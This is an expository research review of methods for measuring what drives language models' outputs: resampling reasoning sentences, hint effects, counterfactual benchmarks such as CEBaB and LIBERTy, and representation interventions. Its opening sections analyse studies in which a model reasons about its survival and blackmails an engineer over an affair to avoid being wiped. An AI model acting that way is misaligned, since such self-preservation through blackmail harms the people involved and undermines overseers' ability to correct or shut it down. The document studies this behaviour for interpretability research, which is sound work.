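A model may leave out an idea at one point and write it a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again whenever a similar sentence reappeared. They defined an idea's resilience as the number of attempts needed to remove it, and measured importance using only runs in which the idea never came back.

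Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after roughly one to four attempts to remove them. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points if two outcomes were equally common. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements are more like justifications than causes.

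The result for plans follows partly from how it is measured, because a run that never mentions using the affair against Kyle will seldom end in blackmail, whatever made the model drop the idea. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because a model could easily blackmail Kyle without writing about its survival. But the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, so a tendency to avoid shutdown could influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues accept that their measures can't rule this out.

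### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues also examined where in the reasoning a hint has its effect. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's hint had made the model give a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they took one run that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of its reasoning, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and generated 100 continuations each time.

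The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more sentences were copied. The paper calls this "nudged reasoning" because the hint biases many small decisions along the way. The gradual rise goes further than the indirect effect, since it shows that the influence doesn't come only from a last sentence that names the answer.

But the gradual rise may have little to do with the hint. Each run was chosen because it ended in a particular answer, and the text of any such run tends to lead a model towards that answer. The experiment needs a comparison with runs that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Another result does compare reasoning with and without a hint. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

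Du and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to judge moral dilemmas, with and without a cue that favoured one verdict. Without the cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one sentence that lastingly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. With the cue, only 15% did, because the answer was usually almost certain from the start. This is compatible with Macar and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, because Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt and Macar and colleagues took the hint out. A sentence can have no effect on the answer while the hint is present and still influence a model that never saw the hint.

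On maths problems, a limit on the length of the continuation can also distort the comparison. If a model may write only 1,024 more tokens, its success rate may jump late in the reasoning simply because the remaining work now fits the limit. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) added a baseline of fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens. Among 178 combinations of problem and model, only one still showed a jump that fresh attempts could not match. In all nine cases where the total number of tokens matched exactly, continuing the partial reasoning worked better than starting again. Fresh attempts usually did as well when given more tokens, so the partial reasoning mostly saved computation.

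### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues tested whether the source of an edit matters by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail or, in a second scenario, whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, asked a question, suggested a pause, considered the consequences or proposed an alternative. Some were handwritten, some came from another model's reasoning, and some from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the rest, the model generated many possible next sentences at the chosen point, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

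The first three types barely changed the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. Macar and colleagues also classified what happened in the 128 characters after each insertion, and repeated this part of the study on maths problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
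|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, but hardly changed the final decision. This suggests the models often reacted to the handwritten sentence but later returned to the original plan. In maths, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones and were much less likely to have no effect. The advantage of resampling therefore depends on the task.

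The large difference in final decisions can't come from who wrote the sentence. Apart from random draws, a model's next words depend only on the text before them. If a researcher typed exactly the sentence $a$ that the model might have written after $s$, the outcomes would have the same distribution:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid s, do(a)) = P(\text{outcome} \mid s, a)$$

The difference must come from the words and how well they fit their context. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", came straight after the idea that Kyle's lover might have his passcode and rejected it. Both express doubt, but only the resampled one objects to a particular plan. In the geometry problem, too, the sentence that mattered was the one that named a specific point. Resampling can thus produce a compound edit that both adds doubt and makes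 it more specific.

Macar and colleagues tried to make artificial sentences more natural by having an AI agent write them with access to the model's token probabilities. These sentences were still less effective than resampled ones. They take this as evidence that matching the model's own distribution matters more than the probability of the words. The result would also fit the simpler explanation that the resampled sentences made better objections. Someone could test between these explanations by writing objections that are just as specific but that the model would be unlikely to produce.

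Another possible explanation is that models recognise a sentence they didn't write and discount it. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh et al., 2026) tested this on four open models. The models did no better than chance at detecting whether their reasoning had been changed, and usually only slightly better than chance when the prompt warned of possible tampering. When told that one step had changed, they located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a paraphrased or deleted step in only a few percent of cases.

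A doubt that a researcher writes into a model's reasoning is relevant to the task, so the model probably wouldn't report it as foreign. The model is therefore unlikely to discount the doubt deliberately, but it could still correct for it. It can return to its earlier plan because most of the preceding text supports that plan, without identifying any sentence as an edit.

### Deleted words and unfamiliar inputs

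Explanation methods that delete words from a text had this problem earlier. Like TextFooler's ranking of words, they treat a word as important if the model's confidence falls when the word is missing. Deleting "great" from the noodle review leaves "The noodles were", which is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the reviews in the training data. A model may respond to that difference as well as to the missing praise.

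Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that editing the input caused the drop for a given trained model, but they object to how people interpret it. Readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's response to unfamiliar text also depends on its random starting weights and training settings.

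One example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a special mask token and compares the two outputs. Every explanation therefore depends on what the classifier predicts for the mask token, which it never learned because the token didn't appear in training.

To make the strange inputs familiar, Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary texts and on copies with at least half the words removed. These classifiers were 0.7 percentage points less accurate on ordinary texts, on average, but up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. Measured importance also changed. On one dataset, removing the words that a search had identified as important lowered a standard classifier's confidence by 56 points, but lowered a retrained classifier's confidence by only 32.

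However, the retrained classifier is a different model, so its explanations don't necessarily apply to one already in use. Resampling doesn't change the model and restricts the edits to text that the model might write. Cutting the reasoning short also avoids unnatural replacement sentences, which is why *LIFT* (2025) includes it as an extra check. But it forces the model to answer in the middle of an argument, which may also be unfamiliar to the model.

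### When an unnatural edit is the right test

Resampling shows how much a sentence matters compared with what the model would otherwise have written at that point. If the model writes "12 + 13 = 25" in nearly every continuation, the step has an advantage of about zero, even if the answer depends on it completely. Du and colleagues give a similar example, in which a strong model evaluates a logical expression, and regard zero as the correct result for their purpose. But that result doesn't show what would happen if the step were wrong. Testing that requires writing in a wrong step. Keeping only continuations that differ from the original doesn't solve the problem, because there may be hardly any.

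The same limit appears in an experiment in which Macar and colleagues had a small Qwen model decide whether to interview job applicants. Runs that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect by their measure because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. The same sentence might well cause a rejection if it were inserted into a run whose outcome was still open, and this would not contradict their result because the situation is different.

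Unnatural edits are the right test of how a model responds to unusual text. A developer might want to insert a standard warning into a model's reasoning to prevent blackmail, or begin the reasoning with text from a stronger model. The weak effect of handwritten sentences is direct evidence about the warning, because the warning would be handwritten too. Testing with resampled doubts would make the warning look much more effective than it is.

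Outside researchers often can't run either kind of test on the strongest models because, as Napa and colleagues note, the interfaces of leading commercial models don't let users write the start of the model's reasoning. The published comparisons therefore come mostly from open models, and how the leading commercial models respond to such edits is largely unknown.

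## Texts generated from a known causal model

Reber and colleagues had no true effect to check their estimates against for properties such as helpfulness. Other researchers have tried to supply reference effects by building sets of paired texts, which they use to test explanation methods. These methods estimate how much a concept, such as food quality in a restaurant review, influences a model's output. The researchers withhold the second text of each pair from the method, then compare its estimate with the actual difference between the model's outputs on the two texts.

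### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) started with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant booking site OpenTable. Paid workers changed what each review conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise to positive, negative or unknown (expressing no view). The result was 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text for the four aspects, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars, and a version with terrible lobster gets two.

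Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict the star ratings and measured how its predictions changed between the two versions of a review. The table shows the average rise in stars when an aspect changes from negative to positive.

| | Food | Service | Ambiance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' ratings | 1.84 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| BERT's predictions | 1.90 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 0.75 |

BERT's reactions to food and noise were close to the workers', but it reacted more strongly to service and ambiance.

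They then tested six explanation methods against a simple matching baseline. To estimate the effect of bad food on a review, the baseline finds another original review with bad food and the same labels for the other three aspects, and compares BERT's outputs on the two reviews. No method beat it at capturing both the direction and the size of the effects, and only two matched it on any of the three error measures.

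The comparison was uneven, as Abraham and colleagues point out. The baseline had predicted labels for all four aspects and information about which change to estimate, while several of the other methods had neither. A method without the label for service might attribute part of the effect of service to food, if good restaurants tend to do well on both. *MCCE* (2024) tests explanation methods with one or two of the four aspects withheld.

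The reference effects have problems too. In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the target aspect had the intended value, but the labels cover only the four aspects. One edit changed "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant" to "an extremely loud restaurant", which added the noise but also removed the mention of a hotel. In another review, one version says "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and another says "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The labels record only a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, but the rating rises from one star to five, compared with an average rise of 0.91 stars for that change. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), which uses 19,684 pairs from CEBaB as training data, reasonably calls the edited reviews "approximate counterfactuals".

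### A causal model that includes the writer

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human editors with a structural causal model. Its equations determine the characteristics of an invented person, and GPT-4o turns those characteristics into a text. To make a counterfactual text, they change one characteristic, recalculate everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again. They built three datasets this way.

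| Type of text | What the model predicts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with nurses | No, verbal or physical violence at work | 1,317 | 351 |
| Posts asking for medical advice | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 |
| Personal statements for job applications (CVs) | Applicant's quality, on three levels | 998 | 313 |

One of the published CVs belongs to a 41-year-old Black woman in digital marketing who has a high school education, nine years of experience and a low socioeconomic status. The equations code each characteristic as a whole number. Race $R$ is 0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for White and 3 for Asian, gender $G$ is 0 for women and 1 for men, and age group $A$ is 1 for people aged 33 to 44. Writing $[\cdot]$ for rounding to the nearest permitted value, the other equations are

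$$\begin{aligned}
\text{education: } E &= [0.4(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E] \\
\text{socioeconomic status: } S &= [0.45E + 0.25A + \varepsilon_S] \\
\text{work experience: } W &= [0.5A + 0.3E + \varepsilon_W] \\
\text{volunteering: } V &= [0.2E + 0.3S + \varepsilon_V] \\
\text{certificates: } C &= [0.15(E + W) + \varepsilon_C] \\
\text{quality: } Q &= [0.3(E + V + C + W) + \varepsilon_Q]
\end{aligned}$$

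Each $\varepsilon$ is a noise term, drawn at random from a normal distribution.

Suppose the experimenter wants to know what this woman's CV would have contained if she were White. Following Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals, the experimenter keeps all her random draws, sets $R$ to 2, and works through the equations again in order. The draws in this table are invented, but they fit her published characteristics.

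| Characteristic | Random draw | With $R = 0$ (Black) | With $R = 2$ (White) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0 | 0.4: high school | 1.2: bachelor's degree |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.1 | 0.35: low | 0.8: medium |
| Work experience | 0.2 | 0.7: 6–10 years | 1.0: 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | −0.3 | −0.3: none | 0.2: none |
| Certificates | 0.1 | 0.25: none | 0.4: none |
| Quality | 0.1 | 0.4: not recommended | 0.7: potential hire |

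GPT-4o then writes a CV for each column. Both prompts contain the same template, which outlines the structure of a real personal statement, and the same persona, a few invented facts about the applicant (for example, that they once paused a family dinner to explain a marketing test). Toker and colleagues set the temperature to zero because random word choices would differ between the two versions for reasons outside the causal model. This makes the texts less varied, so the template and persona add variety as further noise terms in the causal model.

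### Individual effects, average effects and their order

Let $f(x)$ be the probabilities that a model gives to the possible labels for text $x$. When a concept $C$ changes from $c$ to $c'$, the average causal concept effect (CaCE) is

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C = c')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C = c)\big]$$

The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) compares two versions of one text. With $\varepsilon$ for all of that text's noise terms,

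$$\text{ICaCE}(x_\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C = c'),\, \varepsilon\big] - f(x_\varepsilon) = f(\tilde{x}_\varepsilon) - f(x_\varepsilon)$$

where $\tilde{x}_\varepsilon$ is the regenerated text. The second equality holds because fixed noise and deterministic writing leave only one possible counterfactual text.

CEBaB measures the distance between an estimated effect and the individual effect. Toker and colleagues also wanted to score methods that report importance on an arbitrary scale, so they introduced order-faithfulness. Let $I_k(a)$ be the true effect of change $a$ on the probability of label $k$, and $M_k(a)$ the method's estimate. For two changes $a$ and $b$ to the same text and $K$ labels, the score is

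$$\text{OF} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(I_k(a) - I_k(b)\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(M_k(a) - M_k(b)\big)\Big]$$

averaged over texts and pairs of changes. For example, if more education raises the chance of the top label by 30 points and greater age raises it by 10, a method that scores them 6 and 2 has the order right. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

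### Matching did best, editing did poorly

Toker and colleagues trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on texts from the same causal models, and gave Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o only instructions. All five language models are from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the results for six of the eight explanation methods. The first two columns of numbers are averages over models and datasets, and a lower error is better.

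| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | For DeBERTa | For GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match on a trained DeBERTa's representation | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Match on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Match on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Match on general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Edit the text with a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
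| Erase the concept from the representation | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | – |

The matching methods search a set of existing texts for similar ones with the new value of the concept. The best-scoring method measures similarity using a DeBERTa model trained on the same prediction task, so when it explains DeBERTa, it relies on a near copy of the model being explained. Its lead over the next method is 0.10 for DeBERTa and 0.02 for GPT-4o. When the methods ranked whole concepts by their importance to GPT-4o in the CV data, this method scored 0.643, the lowest of the six that Toker and colleagues tested on that model.

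Editing with a language model did about as well as guessing, although Gat and colleagues had found in 2023 that it beat matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think editing did well there because people and language models both make small edits, so a model could score well by imitating human editors. Their own test may favour matching in a similar way. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the texts that the matching methods retrieve from scratch, whereas the editing method had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro revise an existing text.

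The editing prompt was probably not the best available either. Toker and colleagues say they chose the most successful of four prompts, which names the concepts that must stay fixed and those that may change. But in their results, it scored 0.54 for order-faithfulness and another prompt scored 0.58. The difference is too small to change the overall ranking.

### Low sensitivity to demographic concepts

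Toker and colleagues also used the pairs to measure how strongly a concept affects each model's predictions. They added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three labels, so the score runs from 0 to 2. The last row of the table gives the effect on the label in the causal model itself.

| | CV: race | CV: gender | CV: age | CV: education | Nurse: race | Nurse: gender | Nurse: age | Nurse: department |
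|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 | 0.799 | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 | 1.308 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.227 |
| GPT-4o | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 | 0.679 | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 | 1.203 |
| Causal model | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 | 1.357 | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 | 1.232 |

They conclude that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because developers train them to avoid bias. The CV results for GPT-4o fit this, but GPT-4o was the only proprietary model in the study. Its scores were also low for certificates (0.227) and volunteering (0.251), which are not demographic concepts. In the nurse interviews, however, GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the five models to race.

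Llama's scores for the nurses are almost the same for every concept, including the department where the nurse works. This looks more like a general effect of rewriting the text than a tendency to avoid demographic information. The three trained models could learn the invented equations from their training texts, but the other two were given no labelled examples, so there is no reason to expect them to match the last row.

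### Total and direct effects of race

The sensitivity scores measure total effects. In the CV equations, race does not appear in the formula for quality, so the effect of 0.636 comes entirely through education and the variables it affects. A model that used only qualifications would still appear sensitive to race in this test.

An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model treats equally qualified people differently needs the direct effect. Let $x(r, m)$ be the text for race $r$ and mediators $m$, such as education, and let $m_r$ be the values those mediators take when race is $r$. Changing race from $r$ to $r'$ gives

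$$\text{total} = f\big(x(r', m_{r'})\big) - f\big(x(r, m_r)\big), \qquad \text{direct} = f\big(x(r', m_r)\big) - f\big(x(r, m_r)\big)$$

The table shows the chance that two invented hiring models give the marketing applicant a favourable label.

| Version of the CV | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Black, high school | 20% | 20% |
| White, high school | 20% | 40% |
| White, bachelor's degree | 50% | 50% |

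The total effect of race is 30 percentage points for both models, but the direct effect is zero for model A and 20 points for model B. Comparing only the first and last rows doesn't show whether a model only rewards education or also favours White applicants.

The experimenter can easily produce the middle row by giving GPT-4o the new race with the old values of everything else, much like the direct swaps of gender and race in medical questions. Toker and colleagues note that their graphs allow for both direct and indirect effects, but their sensitivity scores do not separate the two.

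The same problem may explain GPT-4o's high sensitivity to race in the nurse interviews. In those equations, race and gender help determine the department. One published edit changes a nurse from male to female, which in turn moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care. A change of race can also move a nurse to another department, and GPT-4o reacted strongly to departments. GPT-4o might therefore be responding to the dangers of the department and not to race at all.

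The total effect is the right measure for a different question, such as how much of the existing inequality in education a hiring model would pass on. Answering that question would require realistic equations. The CV equations are loosely based on US labour statistics, but they treat race as a number, and each one-unit increase in that number adds 0.4 to the education score.

### When the whole text changes

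The regenerated text can differ in ways that the equations don't specify. Toker and colleagues print two versions of the marketing applicant's CV in which only her socioeconomic status differs, low in one and medium in the other. GPT-4o reworded most of the statement. Only the second version says that she has "embraced opportunities to lead teams" and increased client engagement, both of which a recruiter would probably value.

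The formal causal model treats GPT-4o as the function that turns characteristics into text, so anything it writes differently after the change, including these additions, counts as an effect of the change rather than an error. The reference effect is therefore exact by definition, but it depends on GPT-4o's writing habits, and another generator could give a different effect for the same equations.

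A reference edit would help here too. An experimenter could list the same characteristics in a different order, have GPT-4o write the CV again and measure how much the hiring model's prediction changes. If it changed as much as it does when socioeconomic status is changed, most of the apparent effect would come from rewording.

The generator also doesn't always include the characteristics. Human annotators found 97.9% of them stated or implied in the nurse interviews but only 84.7% in the CVs, possibly because GPT-4o tends to leave out socially sensitive details. Some random variation between the two versions may remain even at temperature zero.

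Toker and colleagues accept that their references are "silver", because both the texts and the process that generates them are synthetic. They consider the references gold relative to that process, because the texts follow Pearl's procedure exactly. They argue that the equations don't have to match the world, because an explanation is faithful if it describes the model under test, whether that model learned real or artificial causes. They add that a growing share of real text comes from language models anyway.

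The reply convincingly supports the claim that one method explained these models better on these texts. It does not show that the same method would do better on real CVs, and the reversal between CEBaB and LIBERTy is a reason to doubt that it would. Both benchmarks measure exactly what happens when one string replaces another, but they differ in which string counts as the right counterfactual. For real CVs, we have no equations that could determine which string is right.

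### Changing the representation instead of the text

Some researchers avoid writing a second text and change the model's internal representation, the numbers that it computes from the input. CausaLM does this by giving BERT extra training so that its representation no longer reveals the treated concept but still reveals chosen control concepts. The quantity that the training minimises is, in outline,

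$$L = L_{\text{language}} + L_{\text{control}} - \lambda L_{\text{treated}}$$

The first term covers BERT's ordinary language tasks. The second is the error in predicting the control concept. The third is subtracted, so it rewards errors in predicting the treated concept. Feder and colleagues then compare classifiers built on the original and retrained versions of BERT. They take the concept's effect to be the average total absolute difference between the two classifiers' probabilities.

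CausaLM tests its method on template sentences about people's moods, in which names and pronouns can be swapped to find the true effect on the classifier. The table compares CausaLM with INLP, a method that removes a concept from the representation without protecting any other concepts.

| Concept and its link to mood in the data | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, no link | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
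| Gender, strong link | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, no link | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, strong link | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are within 0.04 of the true effects, although its smallest estimate is three times too large. INLP overestimates every effect, possibly because it also removes information about other concepts. But on CEBaB, INLP matched the simple baseline on one error measure and CausaLM matched it on none.

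Feder and colleagues found that a classifier could identify gender from the retrained BERT's representation only slightly better than chance. Accuracy on the control concepts was 2 to 10 points lower than with the original BERT. They acknowledge that the training could have damaged the representation of concepts they did not test, which would be an off-target change inside the model.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the missing verb should agree with "boy". They changed BERT's representation of the subject from singular to plural, then checked the result with separate classifiers, called probes. An intervention is complete if the probe for the subject now classifies it as plural, and selective if the output of the probe for the other noun,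 "keys", is unchanged.

Let $\hat{P}$ be a probe's probabilities after the intervention, $P^*$ the intended probabilities for the subject and $P$ the original probabilities for the other noun. With $\delta$ for half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities,

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}_{\text{subject}}, P^*), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m}$$

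where $m$ is the largest possible change. Methods that only remove a property need a slightly different formula for completeness, because the probe should then find singular and plural equally likely. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing scores badly even though it is perfectly selective. The table shows four of the six methods in BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable setting.

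| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Even AlterRep disturbed the other noun. If the probe had initially been certain that "keys" was plural, a selectivity of 0.72 would mean its confidence fell to 72%. AlterRep was the most reliable method in only the last three of BERT's twelve layers. In the earlier layers, FGSM and two related methods did better, and no method was reliable in every layer.

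Canby and colleagues suggest that removal works poorly because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the altered representation doesn't correspond to any possible text. Something similar could explain why erasure did badly on LIBERTy's medical posts, the only dataset where Toker and colleagues thought erasure made sense. Erasing the information about fever leaves the model with no information about whether the patient has one, but the reference text describes a patient without a fever.

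The study covers one model, one grammatical task and one property that should have stayed the same. An intervention on race in a CV should not change education, age, experience or tone, and the researcher would need a probe to check each of these. A reader of the regenerated CV can see that the applicant now leads teams, but a similar change in the representation would be missed without a probe for leadership.
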